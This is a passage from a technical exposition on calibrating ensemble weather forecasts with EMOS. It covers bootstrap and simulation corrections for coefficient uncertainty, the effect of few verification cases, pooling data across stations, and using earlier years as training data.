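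Maximum likelihood divides the sum of squared residuals by n instead of n − 2, which lowers the coverage to about 85%. Estimating more coefficients also lowers the coverage. With an intercept and five weights estimated from the same 20 cases, the interval would cover about 83% for a typical forecast, or about 75% with the maximum likelihood variance.

The next table gives the coverage of the nominal 90% plug-in interval, with the n − 2 divisor, at several distances from the centre. The distances are in standard deviations of the training forecasts.

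| Training cases | At the centre | 2 standard deviations away | 3 standard deviations away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 78% | 71% |
| 20 | 87% | 84% | 80% |
| 40 | 89% | 87% | 85% |
| 100 | 90% | 89% | 88% |

Suppose the training forecasts averaged 10 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C. A forecast of 22 °C in the first hot spell of the year is then three standard deviations above the training mean. With 20 training cases, the 90% interval for such a forecast contains the observed temperature only 80% of the time, on a day when users may care about the forecast more than usual.

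Too few training data distort the far tails more than the middle of the distribution. At the centre of the data with n = 20, the plug-in distribution gives a probability of 0.27% to an error of more than three times s. The correct probability is 0.9%, more than three times as high. This ratio grows as the event becomes rarer.

Bayesian statisticians obtain the same t distribution by averaging the forecast over all possible coefficient values, weighting each by its plausibility given the data. This requires a prior, a set of weights chosen before seeing the data, and some priors make the forecast probabilities match the observed frequencies. Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025), in *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, applied the idea to climate extremes. When they fitted a generalized extreme value distribution to 50 annual values by maximum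 likelihood, simulated years exceeded the estimated 200-year level more than twice as often as they should have. Suitable priors remove this bias entirely for the normal and several other distributions, but for the full generalized extreme value distribution the researchers found only a prior that greatly reduces it.

### The predictive bootstrap

EMOS lets the variance depend on the ensemble, and Siegert and colleagues knew of no published formula that accounts for the uncertainty of its coefficients. They approximated this uncertainty by resampling, using the predictive bootstrap that Harris proposed in 1989. For the four-coefficient model the procedure has five steps:

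1. Take the n training cases, each consisting of an ensemble mean, an ensemble variance and an observation. Draw n cases from them at random with replacement, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all.
2. Fit a, b, c and d to this new training set by maximum likelihood.
3. Repeat the first two steps K times, which gives K sets of coefficients.
4. Apply each set to today's ensemble mean and variance, which gives K normal distributions.
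5. Average the K distributions with equal weights.

If μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation from the k-th set, the forecast probability of a value of at most t is

(1/K) Σ Φ( (t − μₖ)/σₖ ).

The variance of this mixture is the average of the σₖ² plus the variance of the μₖ. The second term is the uncertainty about the mean that the plug-in forecast omits. As in the regression formula, it grows when today's forecast lies far from the training data, because differences among the resampled slopes then produce larger differences among the μₖ.

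Averaging over resampled fits adds probability to the tails, as an invented example shows. Suppose the plug-in forecast has a mean of 2.7 °C and a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, which gives a 3.6% probability of frost. Three resampled fits have the same standard deviation but means of 1.7, 2.7 and 3.7 °C. Their frost probabilities are 12.9%, 3.6% and 0.7%, which average 5.7%. The average is higher than the plug-in probability because the colder fit adds 9.3 percentage points and the warmer one removes only 2.9.

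Resampling single cases assumes that the cases are independent. For daily forecasts, Siegert and colleagues point to block resampling, which draws runs of consecutive days. When a fit pools many stations, the resampling should draw whole days, because station reports from the same day are not independent and the K fits would otherwise differ too little.

### Tests on annual, seasonal and daily forecasts

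Siegert and colleagues tested the corrections on forecasts with very different amounts of data. The annual forecasts came from a ten-member Canadian climate model ensemble started on 1 January of each year, and predicted the mean temperature of the following twelve months at each grid box. The ensemble variance did not help predict the errors, so the researchers used ordinary regression and the exact t result. They trained on the previous 25 years, after removing linear trends, and tested on 1991 to 2010. The plug-in 90% intervals contained 81% of the observations, compared with 89% for the t distribution. The t distribution also made the U-shaped PIT histogram almost flat and improved both the CRPS and the logarithmic score at most grid boxes.

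Coverage fell to 81%, whereas the formula gives 88% for 25 training cases near the centre of the data. Forecasts far from the training average may explain part of the difference, since the t result allows for them and restored the coverage. The 81% is itself uncertain, because there were only 20 test years and errors at neighbouring grid boxes are correlated.

The seasonal test used 20 winters of Met Office forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, an index based on the pressure difference between the Azores and Iceland. Siegert and colleagues fitted EMOS to 19 winters, forecast the remaining one, and repeated this for each winter, with 500 bootstrap samples. The resampled distributions differed widely, and their average was wider and had heavier tails than the plug-in forecast. The logarithmic score hardly changed in most winters, but it improved in 1994, 2005 and 2010, when the observation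 fell well into the tail. They acknowledge that this suggests a benefit, but that three winters out of 20 are too few to establish one.

The daily test had far more data, with 8,879 forecasts of temperature two days ahead at a grid point near New York City, from May 1990 to September 2014. These were reforecasts, which a weather centre produces for past dates with one fixed version of its model. The researchers fitted EMOS on moving windows of many lengths, with 50 bootstrap samples for each forecast. The bootstrap improved the scores for short windows and even for those with hundreds of training cases. The difference vanished only for very long windows.

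| Best window near New York | Plug-in forecast | With the bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| By CRPS | 60 days | 50 days |
| By logarithmic score | 400 days | 50 days |

Plug-in forecasts from short windows give too little probability to the tails, and the logarithmic score penalises this heavily. Without the bootstrap correction, only a longer window reduced these penalties, but it followed the seasons less well. The bootstrap corrected the tails, so the short window that suited the drifting bias also had the best logarithmic score. If a long window scores best, a forecaster should therefore check whether the coefficients are stable or whether the extra data are only reducing the plug-in forecast's error in the tails. The CRPS depended much more on window length than on the bootstrap.

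With a 50-day window, the PIT histogram showed that the predictive distributions went from too narrow to slightly too wide. *Probabilistic temperature forecasting based on an ensemble AR modification* (2015) cites a result by Gneiting and Ranjan that a weighted average of predictive distributions is overdispersed. This explains the direction of the error better than its size, because the resampled fits are themselves somewhat too narrow, which reduces the overdispersion. The histograms also showed a bias that remained after the bootstrap, and resampling cannot remove a fault common to every EMOS fit.

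The correction does not always help. For the European Centre's seasonal forecasts of European temperature, three months ahead, it left the PIT histogram unchanged and improved the scores at only half of the grid boxes. Siegert and colleagues found no case where it made forecasts worse on average. Since the 50 extra fits take little computation, that is a good reason to use the correction with short windows.

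### Moving the quantiles to where they belong

A different remedy adjusts the probability levels of the plug-in distribution. In the regression example with 20 cases, the plug-in 95% quantile has only a 93.7% chance of exceeding the observation, while the plug-in 96.2% quantile has the desired 95% chance. A forecaster who knew the true chance for every plug-in quantile could correct the whole distribution this way.

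Gaetan, Giummolè and Mameli (2024), in *Calibrated EMOS*, estimate these true chances by simulation, using a method that Fonseca and colleagues published in 2014:

1. Fit the EMOS coefficients to the training data as usual.
2. Treat the fitted model as the truth, and draw new observations from it for every training case.
3. Refit the coefficients to the simulated observations, and repeat this B times.
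4. For a level such as 90%, compute the 90% quantile of today's forecast from each refitted model. Then compute the probability that the original fitted model places below each of these quantiles, and average the B probabilities.

The average estimates C(α), the true coverage of the plug-in α quantile. If the plug-in distribution gives probability F(z) to values of at most z, the calibrated predictive distribution gives them probability C(F(z)). For instance, if C(0.90) is 0.75, the plug-in 90% quantile becomes the 75% quantile of the calibrated distribution.

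Gaetan and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data, with ten distinguishable members and 25 training cases. They then applied it to daily wind speeds at two German stations, again with 25 training cases. The 50 European Centre members used there are interchangeable, and the models need only four or five coefficients. The table gives the coverage of upper prediction limits for maximum likelihood fits.

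| Data and distribution | Coefficients | 90% limit, plug-in | 90% limit, calibrated | 99% limit, plug-in | 99% limit, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, log-normal | 13 | 73.9% | 88.7% | 87.2% | 97.7% |
| Simulated, truncated normal | 13 | 75.2% | 89.8% | 88.9% | 98.7% |
| Station 90, log-normal | 4 | 87.8% | 90.6% | 98.1% | 99.2% |
| Station 90, extreme value | 5 | 86.5% | 90.3% | 95.9% | 97.9% |
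| Station 183, truncated logistic | 4 | 86.5% | 89.8% | 97.1% | 98.9% |
| Station 183, truncated normal | 4 | 86.6% | 90.1% | 96.2% | 98.4% |

The number of coefficients has the largest effect in this table. Fitting thirteen coefficients to 25 cases lowers coverage by about 15 percentage points at the 90% limit, while fitting four or five lowers it by two to four. The larger loss is expected, because an ordinary regression with ten predictors and 25 cases would also cover only about three-quarters of outcomes. A forecaster with interchangeable members can avoid most of the problem by using the ensemble mean.

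Calibration also improved the scores in the simulations. For the log-normal model, the average CRPS fell from 14.34 to 12.79 and the logarithmic score from 10.45 to 4.84. Before calibration, minimum CRPS fits did worse than likelihood fits, with a coverage of 71.5% at the 90% limit and a CRPS of 15.09. A likely reason is that they are less precise in small samples, which can outweigh the advantage of fitting and testing with the same score.

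To forecast temperature at the Illasi station in northern Italy, Gaetan and colleagues used single runs of 26 climate models as an ensemble and estimated 29 coefficients from only 40 days of data. The calibrated forecasts had better scores and coverage than the plug-in forecasts at every lead time from one to ten days. However, climate simulations do not start from each day's observed weather, so they carry little information about a particular day, and the comparison did not include a simpler model. The result shows that calibration can improve forecasts from an overfitted model, but it does not justify fitting one.

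At 188 German stations, calibration brought coverage closer to nominal for both 20-day and 40-day windows, and the gain was larger for the 20-day window. One station took about 34 minutes on a computer with 37 cores. At that rate, all 188 would take more than four days. This matters for research on long archives, but much less for issuing a single day's forecasts.

The method simulates from the fitted model, so it depends on the assumed distribution. At station 90, the truncated normal and truncated logistic distributions fitted the wind data poorly, and the results were unsatisfactory. When the distribution is badly chosen, the adjusted forecasts still improve on the plug-in forecasts but are not well calibrated. The predictive bootstrap estimates the coefficients' uncertainty by resampling real observations, so that step relies less on the assumed distribution, but it also builds its forecast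 from normal curves.

### The spread coefficient is the hardest to learn

The spread coefficient d takes more data to estimate than the other coefficients. The forecaster can estimate the mean directly from the errors, but can estimate d only from the tendency of large errors to occur on days with large spread. A single day's squared error is a very noisy measure of that day's variance, as the low spread-skill correlation of even a perfect ensemble shows.

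A standard calculation measures the difficulty. Let r be the share of the average predictive variance that comes from the spread term dS², and let v again be the standard deviation of the ensemble variance divided by its average. If the predictive variance does not change too strongly from day to day, the standard error of r from n independent cases is about

√(2/n) / v.

With n = 40 and v = 0.5, this standard error is 0.45, which is large for a quantity that must lie between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 800 cases, or 200 if the ensemble's spread varies more, with v = 1. By comparison, 40 cases are enough to estimate a constant bias to within 0.16σ, which adds only 2.5% to the forecast's squared error.

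Because d cannot be negative, this noise can produce estimates of exactly zero. If half of the true average variance came from the spread, and v were 0.5, about one 40-day window in eight would still give a zero. Chance may therefore explain the zero that Gneiting and colleagues obtained for Hope Airport, where the spread-skill correlation was 0.11 in the training window and 0.33 over six months. A correlation of 0.33 measured from 40 independent cases has a standard error of at least 0.14, so a value of 0.11 would not be surprising even if the relation between spread and error had not changed. The pooled stations supplied more information than 40 single cases, but how much more is unclear. The relation may have weakened that spring, or the window may have been too short to show it.

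The North Atlantic Oscillation forecasts are an even starker example. Over 20 winters, the correlation between the ensemble's standard deviation and the absolute error was 0.45, but leaving out the winter of 2010 reduced it by a third, to 0.3.

An error in d does little harm on an average day, because c compensates for it. In the invented temperature example, c = 1.5 and d = 0.7. If the ensemble variance averages 2, a fit that doesn't capture the relation between ensemble variance and forecast uncertainty would give d = 0 and c = 2.9. The forecast probability of frost would then be about 6% on both days, instead of 3% on the settled day and 10% on the unsettled one. Coverage over many days would still look about right, so the forecaster would notice the problem only by checking settled and unsettled days separately.

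With very few cases, fixing d at zero can be sensible, as in the annual forecasts, where the ensemble variance had no skill. Near New York, where data were plentiful, the model with a spread term was better. Averaging bootstrap fits is a compromise. If some fits give d = 0 and others a large d, the average responds to the spread, but less strongly than the fits with a large d.

### How few verification cases hide the fault

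The forecaster who lacks training data usually lacks test data too, and a short test can miss a considerable miscalibration. Coverage is a proportion, like the share of heads in a series of coin tosses. If the true coverage is p and the test has N independent cases, the observed coverage has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p)/N ).

| Independent test cases | Standard error for a 90% interval | Standard error for a 66⅔% interval |
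|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 points | 10.5 points |
| 39 | 4.8 points | 7.5 points |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 1.5 points |
| 3,576 | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |

In the regression example with 20 training cases, the plug-in interval had a true coverage of 87% instead of 90%. In a test of 20 forecasts, it would contain 17.5 observations on average, compared with 18 for a perfectly calibrated interval. The calibrated interval would itself contain 16 or fewer about 13% of the time, and the shortfall reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 600 independent forecasts. At station 90, which had 3,576 forecasts, the central 67% intervals covered 61.3% of observations with the plug-in log-normal model and 66.7% with the calibrated one, a gap several times larger than chance would explain.

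PIT histograms have the same weakness. With 100 calibrated forecasts and ten bars, each bar holds ten cases on average, with a standard deviation of three. Random variation of this size can hide a slight U shape or produce one when the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

Dependence between cases makes the problem worse. The Washington pressure test had thousands of observations but only 39 days. If all stations had shared the same error each day, the standard error of the coverage would have been 7.5 percentage points. The reported coverage of 65.9% for a 66⅔% interval was therefore partly luck, or the errors at different stations were far from identical. Gneiting and colleagues did not expect flat histograms from so few days with such strong correlation between stations.

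Measures of skill are just as uncertain. Siegert, Stephenson and colleagues (2018), in *A Bayesian framework for verification and recalibration of ensemble forecasts*, analysed the 20 North Atlantic Oscillation winters and found a 95% probability that the correlation between ensemble mean and observation lies between 0.19 and 0.68. The forecasts almost certainly have some skill, but these data cannot show whether the system is weak or good.

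Simulation can measure how much estimation alone narrows the fitted distribution, without any test data. *Maximum Likelihood and Calibrating Prior Prediction Reliability Bias Reference Charts* describes the procedure. The forecaster chooses a distribution with known coefficients, draws 100,000 training sets of the intended size, and fits the model to each one. For each fit, the forecaster uses the known distribution to calculate the exact probability of exceeding the predicted quantile. The average of these probabilities is the true exceedance rate. For an exponential distribution and ten training values, the plug-in 99% quantile is exceeded 2.3% of the time instead of 1%. For the normal distribution, the result does not depend on the chosen mean and variance, so it applies even when the real ones are unknown.

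Such a simulation leaves out drift, dependence between days and errors in the shape of the distribution. If the coverage in a long test falls well below the simulated figure, one of these is the more likely cause, and the forecaster should check for them before widening the forecasts.

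## Borrowing data from other stations

A longer training window supplies more cases, but they are older. A forecaster can instead get more cases from the same few weeks by using other stations. A local fit estimates each station's coefficients from that station's record alone. A regional fit, which some papers call global, pools data from all stations to estimate one shared set of coefficients, as the Washington group did in 2005. Local fits are noisy when the record is short, while regional fits ignore real differences between stations.

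### How much another station is worth

Lerch and Baran (2015), in *Similarity-based semi-local estimation of EMOS models*, estimated EMOS models for 18-hour wind speed forecasts at 1,738 stations in Europe and North Africa. Their archive held only 161 days, and they used 80-day windows. The simplest version of their model had four coefficients, and the fullest, which weighted twelve groups of ensemble members separately, had 15.

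| Fit | Training cases | Cases per coefficient, 4 coefficients | Cases per coefficient, 15 coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 80 | 20 | 5 |
| Group of 25 stations | 2,000 | 500 | 133 |
| Regional | 139,040 | 34,760 | 9,269 |

With 15 coefficients, the local fits failed because the search for the minimum did not converge or produced numerical errors. With four coefficients, the search gave unusable values in about 0.1% of forecast cases, and Lerch and Baran replaced these values with the previous estimates.

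As in the 2005 test, the counts for pooled fits look better than they are, because stations share part of their error on any one day. *Spatial postprocessing of ensemble forecasts for temperature using nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression* compares two ways of modelling this correlation between places. Suppose that the errors at any two of m stations have a correlation of ρ on the same day. For estimating a bias that all stations share, the m stations are then worth only

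m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which is never more than 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.5, as might happen among close neighbours, 25 stations are worth about two. With an average correlation of 0.1 across a continent, 1,738 stations are worth about ten, and 80 days supply some 800 independent cases instead of 139,040. Distant stations therefore add more information than neighbours, provided that the same coefficients suit them.

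Data from other stations often do not improve the forecast. Let σ be the standard deviation of the daily errors at a station and τ the standard deviation of the true bias across stations. A local bias correction from n independent days has an expected squared error of σ²/n. A regional correction, even from unlimited data, has an expected squared error of τ², because it ignores how each station's bias differs from the regional mean. The local correction is better once n exceeds σ²/τ². With σ = 2.5 °C, this threshold is 25 days if τ is 0.5 °C and about 6 days if τ is 1 °C. The full model has more coefficients and needs more days, but the choice still depends on σ and τ.

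### Local against regional fits in practice

*Ensemble model output statistics for wind vectors* tested local and regional fits on 48-hour forecasts from an eight-member Washington ensemble at 79 stations throughout 2008. Each wind component had four coefficients for its mean and variance, so the local fit on 40 days had ten cases per coefficient, while the regional fit on 30 days had roughly 500. The local fit still did better, with an energy score of 1.87 metres per second, compared with 2.01 for the regional fit and 2.47 for the raw ensemble. A different window length would hardly have changed this, since it had made little difference to either fit in the 2007 data.

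The difference was smaller at three wind farms in north-western Hungary, where local fits were only slightly better overall. Baran and Baran (2021), in *Calibration of wind speed ensemble forecasts for power generation*, compared local and regional fits with every window length from 20 to 60 days, using forecasts of the wind 100 metres above the ground. The local fits were better for the longer windows, and both scores levelled off at about 51 days, the length they chose. Their model had five coefficients, so a 51-day window gave the local fit about ten cases per coefficient and the regional fit about 30. Pooling three farms in one corner of a country probably adds little independent information, but it also does little harm because the farms are similar.

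Pooling data across stations does more harm when the domain is large and varied. Kocsis and Baran note that regional fits need far shorter training windows but usually do not suit areas that cover large territories or the whole globe.

### Grouping similar stations

Lerch and Baran proposed semi-local fits, which pool only stations that resemble one another. Their clustering method repeats the following steps every day:

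1. For each station, sort the wind speeds observed during the training window and take 12 equally spaced quantiles. These describe the station's recent climate.
2. Do the same with the errors of the ensemble mean at that station. This gives 12 more numbers, which describe how the forecasts go wrong there.
3. Treat the 24 numbers as the station's coordinates and sort the stations into k groups by k-means clustering. This algorithm assigns each station to the nearest group average, recomputes the averages, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
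4. Pool the training cases within each group and fit one set of EMOS coefficients to them by minimum CRPS.

The method is a regional fit when k = 1 and a local fit when k = 1,738. Regrouping the stations every day lowered the CRPS by 1 to 5% compared with keeping the groups fixed.

In a second version, each station's training set combines its own cases with those of the few stations most similar to it. The similar stations need not be nearby. For Ouessant, an island off north-western France, the best matches by climate and forecast error were mostly coastal and island stations in northern Europe. For Vienna, they were inland stations, mostly in France, Germany and Poland.

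The table gives results for 1 March to 18 May 2014, using the model with four coefficients.

| Training data | CRPS (m/s) | Coverage of 96.2% interval | Average width (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.058 | 67.1% | 3.50 |
| All stations (regional) | 0.957 | 90.3% | 6.36 |
| The station alone (local) | 0.790 | 88.7% | 5.12 |
| The station and its 2 nearest on the map | 0.873 | 90.2% | 5.99 |
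| 70 clusters by climate | 0.836 | 89.8% | 5.68 |
| 70 clusters by forecast errors | 0.789 | 89.9% | 5.25 |
| 70 clusters by both | 0.782 | 89.7% | 5.19 |
| The station and its 2 most similar by both | 0.766 | 89.9% | 5.16 |

Adding data from the two nearest stations made the forecasts 11% worse than using the station alone, while adding data from the two most similar stations made them 3% better. Wind depends heavily on exposure, and a sheltered valley may lie a few kilometres from an open ridge. Clustering stations by both climate and forecast errors improved on the regional fit by 18% and on the local fit by 1%. Lerch and Baran chose the number of clusters and of similar stations using the same days on which they evaluated the forecasts, which could explain part of the small gains over local fits but not the large gain over the regional fit. With clusters, even models with 11 or 15 coefficients,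 which were impossible to fit locally, caused no numerical trouble.

All the fits covered about 90% of observations instead of 96.2%. A lack of data cannot be the main reason, because the regional fit had the same low coverage with thousands of cases per coefficient. The shape of the distribution, or a change between the training days and the forecast days, is a more likely cause, and adding stations does not fix either.

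Semi-local fits compare best with local fits when the training window is short. Baran and Lakatos (2024), in *Clustering-based spatial interpolation of parametric post-processing models*, tested wind forecasts one to ten days ahead over three years, at 506 stations in Europe, Asia and Australia. With 30-day windows, semi-local fits that grouped stations by climate and forecast errors beat local fits from the fourth forecast day onward. With 60-day windows they did so only after day 7, and with 90-day windows local fits were best throughout. Baran and Lakatos (2025), in *Statistical post-processing of operational dual-resolution wind-speed ensemble forecasts*, used 60-day windows and 90 clusters at 8,726 stations. Local fits were better for the first six days, and the two performed equally well after that.

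The data shortage is worse for rare events. A few weeks at one station may contain no gales, which is one reason why *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) fits its EMOS benchmark for wind speed to data from clusters of similar stations.

### Sharing some coefficients and not others

A forecaster need not pool every coefficient. Scheuerer and Büermann (2013), in *Spatially adaptive post-processing of ensemble forecasts for temperature*, share the weights across Germany but keep each station's average temperature separate. Their predictive mean is

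ȳ + b₁(X₁ − X̄₁) + … + bₘ(Xₘ − X̄ₘ),

where ȳ is the average temperature observed at the station during the training window and X̄ₖ is the average forecast of member k there. If a valley station averaged 3 °C while the forecasts for it averaged 5 °C, and today's forecast is 8 °C, a weight of 0.9 gives 3 + 0.9 × (8 − 5) = 5.7 °C. The averages absorb the station's bias, and data from all stations determine the weights. The variance is c₁ξ² + c₂S², where ξ² is the station's own mean squared error in a simple regression over the window, so stations that are hard to forecast receive wider distributions.

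The station averages are still noisy when the window is short. Statisticians reduce such noise by shrinkage, which moves each local estimate part of the way towards the regional one. In the bias example above, the best weight on the local estimate is

τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

With σ = 2.5 °C, τ = 0.5 °C and n = 25, the local estimate has a weight of one half. If a station's forecasts have averaged 1.2 °C too cold, and those across its region 0.2 °C too cold, its forecasts are raised by 0.7 °C. The expected squared error of this correction is 0.125 °C², half that of the local or regional correction alone. With 100 days of data, the weight on the local estimate rises to 0.8.

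Möller, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) apply this idea to a map in *Spatially adaptive, Bayesian estimation for probabilistic temperature forecasts*, using a method they call Markovian EMOS, or MEMOS. The intercept a and the slope b each form a surface over Germany. Before seeing the data, the researchers assume only that nearby points on a surface tend to have similar values, and they estimate from the data how strongly and over what distance. Combining this assumption with the training cases from all stations gives a range of plausible surfaces instead of a single one. To make a forecast, they draw 100 plausible sets of a, b and σ for the station and average the 100 normal distributions. As with the predictive bootstrap, the forecast includes the uncertainty of the coefficients.

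MEMOS was tested on 24-hour temperature forecasts from the European Centre's 50-member ensemble at 518 German stations between March 2010 and April 2011. All fits used a 25-day training window and a variance that did not depend on the ensemble spread.

| Forecast | CRPS (°C) | Mean absolute error (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 2.50 | 2.81 |
| Regional fit | 1.79 | 2.49 |
| Local fit | 1.42 | 1.97 |
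| MEMOS | 1.40 | 1.97 |

Using local instead of regional coefficients lowered the CRPS by 21%, even with only 25 days of training data. MEMOS lowered it by a further 1%, a small but statistically significant gain. MEMOS and the local fit had the same mean absolute error, so this gain came from the distribution around the central forecast. Consistent with this, the PIT histograms still showed underdispersion for the regional and local fits and were flattest for MEMOS. Allowing for uncertain coefficients probably mattered more here than borrowing information from neighbouring stations, though the test did not separate the two effects.

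### Stations with no past observations

A village without a weather station has no training cases. A regional fit still works there, because its coefficients apply anywhere in the region. Local coefficients are fitted to individual stations, so the forecaster has to decide which station's to use.

The 2024 study by Baran and Lakatos matches places by their forecasts, which are available even where there are no observations. The method groups the stations that have observations and fits one EMOS model per group. It then describes each place by its recent ensemble forecasts and gives a new place the coefficients of the group whose average description is closest to its own. To test the method, Baran and Lakatos withheld the observations of 168 stations. Groups formed from forecasts alone beat the regional fit in CRPS by 2.3 to 6% at these stations, depending on lead time, and by 3 to 6.7% at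 the stations with data. Groups formed partly from past errors were best at stations with observations but did worse at the withheld stations. Assigning a place to the geographically closest group was also worse than matching by forecasts.

Scheuerer and Büermann instead interpolate the missing average temperature from surrounding stations, allowing for altitude, and add the uncertainty of this estimate to the predictive variance. The predictive distribution is therefore wider where neighbouring stations disagree.

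Neural networks can learn one relation for all places and apply it directly to a new place. Lakatos (2026), in *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts*, compared three kinds of network with EMOS on 48-hour forecasts for Germany in 2016. She trained the models on 70% of the stations and tested them on all stations. The table includes the transformer, which compares each station with every other and learns how much weight to give each. The models in the first five rows use only the ensemble mean and spread, and those in the last two also use about 40 other predictors, such as altitude and cloud cover. Scores are average CRPS, in °C for temperature and metres per second for wind.

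| Method | Temperature, training stations | Temperature, other stations | Wind, training stations | Wind, other stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.141 | 1.102 | 0.986 | 0.966 |
| Regional EMOS | 0.992 | 0.971 | 0.865 | 0.841 |
| Semi-local EMOS | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| Local EMOS | 0.858 | 1.040 | 0.625 | 1.074 |
| Transformer | 1.002 | 0.989 | 0.867 | 0.856 |
| Regional EMOS, more predictors | 0.894 | 0.889 | 0.806 | 0.769 |
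| Transformer, more predictors | 0.760 | 0.869 | 0.574 | 0.840 |

Local EMOS was the best of the simple models at the stations it was trained on and the worst at the other stations, where its wind forecasts were worse than the raw ensemble. Its 96% intervals there covered only 82% of observations, against 94% at the training stations, although they were about the same width. Local EMOS fitted its coefficients to the exposure of one site and then applied them to a site with a different exposure.

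Regional EMOS, fitted to the latest 30 days for temperature and 35 for wind, did slightly better at the other stations than a transformer trained on about nine years of the same two predictors. With more predictors, the transformer was about 2% better for temperature, while EMOS was clearly better for wind. EMOS also needed longer training windows with the extra predictors, 450 days for temperature and 70 for wind. Semi-local EMOS did not repeat its advantage over regional EMOS for temperature, perhaps because German stations differ less from one another than stations on three continents do.

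### When pooling spoils the forecast for one place

A pooled fit can be calibrated over a region but miscalibrated at every station in it. Suppose that the forecasts are 1 °C too warm at half the stations and 1 °C too cold at the other half, with daily errors of standard deviation 2 °C around these biases. A regional fit would estimate no bias and a variance of 2² + 1² = 5. When its mean is 2 °C, it gives a frost probability of about 19%. The true probability is 31% at the first half of the stations and 7% at the second, which averages to 19%. The pooled PIT histogram would be almost flat, while the histograms for the two groups of stations would slope in opposite directions. Checking coverage at each station would not reveal the bias, because a 90% interval would still contain 90% of the observations there, although nine-tenths of the misses would fall on the same side.

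Differences in predictability between stations also cancel in the regional average. If half the stations are calm inland sites with an error standard deviation of 1 °C and half are mountain sites with 3 °C, the pooled 90% interval covers practically all the observations inland and 78% in the mountains. Average coverage is 89%, close to the nominal 90%.

The wind-vector study uses a reliability index to measure how far a rank histogram is from flat, with zero meaning perfectly flat. The regional fit's index was 0.03 over all 79 stations but 0.24 at Seattle-Tacoma Airport. With at most 291 test days at one station, chance alone would produce about 0.13, so the regional fit's forecasts there were probably miscalibrated. The local fit had an index of 0.09 at the airport and a better energy score (1.94 against 2.06). For one October forecast, the local fit gave the west–east wind component about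 half the variance that the regional fit did.

Pooling can also change what a coefficient measures. If mountain stations always have both a larger ensemble spread and larger errors, a regional fit may produce a large d even if the spread is a poor guide to which days are uncertain at any one station. The estimate of d then mostly reflects differences between stations. Subtracting each station's averages, as Scheuerer and Büermann do for the mean, prevents the equivalent problem with the weights b.

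Stations usually differ because of terrain. One of the networks in Lakatos's study linked stations less than 50 kilometres apart regardless of height. At Feldberg, a Black Forest summit station at 1,490 metres, its forecasts were much worse than a simpler network's. The benefit of correction also varied strongly among the German stations in *Operational convection-permitting COSMO/ICON ensemble predictions at observation sites (CIENS)* (2025). At several stations on the North Sea coast, a more elaborate EMOS model was no better than the simple one until it received spatial inputs.

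A forecaster who pools stations should therefore draw PIT histograms for single stations, or for groups such as coasts, valleys and summits, as well as for the whole region. Coverage will vary somewhat between stations by chance. With 79 test days, as in the 2014 wind test, the coverage of a calibrated 90% interval at one station has a standard error of at least 3.4 percentage points. If coverage varies between stations much more than that, or if the observations outside the interval at a station fall mostly on one side of it, the affected stations need their own coefficients or a different group.

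## Borrowing data from earlier years

A forecaster who needs more training cases can also use data from the same season in earlier years. The station and its terrain stay the same, and last spring's forecast errors probably resemble this spring's more closely than last winter's do. The risk is that weather centres often upgrade their models, which can change the errors.

In the earlier example of a drifting bias, the best moving window left an expected squared error of 0.30 °C² in the correction. Suppose the forecaster instead averages the errors of the 81 days centred on the same date in each of four earlier years. The daily errors have a variance of 6.25 °C², so averaging these 324 errors reduces the noise variance to 6.25/324, or about 0.02 °C². The lag also disappears because the days before and after the date offset one another. This works only if the bias repeats every year. If an upgrade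 has since shifted it by more than about 0.5 °C, the squared shift exceeds the reduction in squared error and the recent window is better.

### Four training schemes

Lang and colleagues compared four ways of handling this trade-off for temperature. All four start from the same normal model,

μ = β₀ + β₁X̄ and log σ = γ₀ + γ₁S,

where X̄ and S are the mean and standard deviation of the ensemble. The coefficients β₀ and β₁ correspond to a and b in the usual notation, while γ₀ and γ₁ take over the work of c and d.

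The plain window uses the latest 40 days and runs the search for the coefficients to its end every day.

The regularised window uses the same 40 days but limits how far the coefficients can move overnight. Scheuerer devised it for rain in Germany, where he pooled about 1,130 stations over 30 days and still saw some coefficients fluctuate unrealistically. He expected the best coefficients to change only a little from one day to the next. A longer window might have calmed them, but he preferred not to tune its length to one data set. His procedure has three steps:

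1. Start today's search from yesterday's coefficients.
2. Let the BFGS algorithm take a single step towards a lower score, then stop it.
3. Use the result for today's forecast and as the starting point for tomorrow.

On the first day there are no earlier coefficients, so the search starts from a guess and takes ten steps. Machine-learning researchers call limiting the number of steps early stopping. The idea is that the first steps make the important adjustments and later ones often fit chance features of the training data. In Scheuerer's test, on forecasts for the whole of 2011, early stopping gave smoother coefficients and slightly better forecasts. The weight on the ensemble mean was fairly stable even without it. The weight on the share of dry members gained the most stability, because it has little influence on the CRPS and so the data determine it poorly.

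Baran and Nemoda found that starting from the previous day's values slightly improved Scheuerer's rain model, but their own gamma model did better with the same fixed starting values every day.

The extended window combines the latest 40 days with the 81 days centred on today's date in each earlier year. With four earlier years, this gives 364 cases instead of the plain window's 40. Möller and colleagues had used a similar set in their vine copula study, with 45 recent days and 91 from each earlier year, because their model had many more coefficients than EMOS. Only 11% of the 364 cases are recent, so EMOS trained on the extended window adapts slowly when the weather model changes.

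The smooth model goes furthest. The forecaster fits it once, to all seasons of several years, and lets the coefficients vary with the day of the year t:

μ = β₀ + f₀(t) + (β₁ + f₁(t)) X̄

log σ = γ₀ + g₀(t) + (γ₁ + g₁(t)) S

The functions f₀, f₁, g₀ and g₁ are smooth curves whose ends meet at the turn of the year. Lang and colleagues built them from cyclic regression splines, which are chains of short curve segments, with a penalty for bending too much. As in the extended window, each part of a curve depends mainly on data from nearby dates. Suppose, for example, that β₀ = 1, the slope is 1 all year, and f₀ falls from 1.2 in January to −1.2 in July. The forecaster then adds 2.2 °C to the ensemble mean in January and subtracts 0.2 °C in July.

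### Fifteen stations and one upgrade

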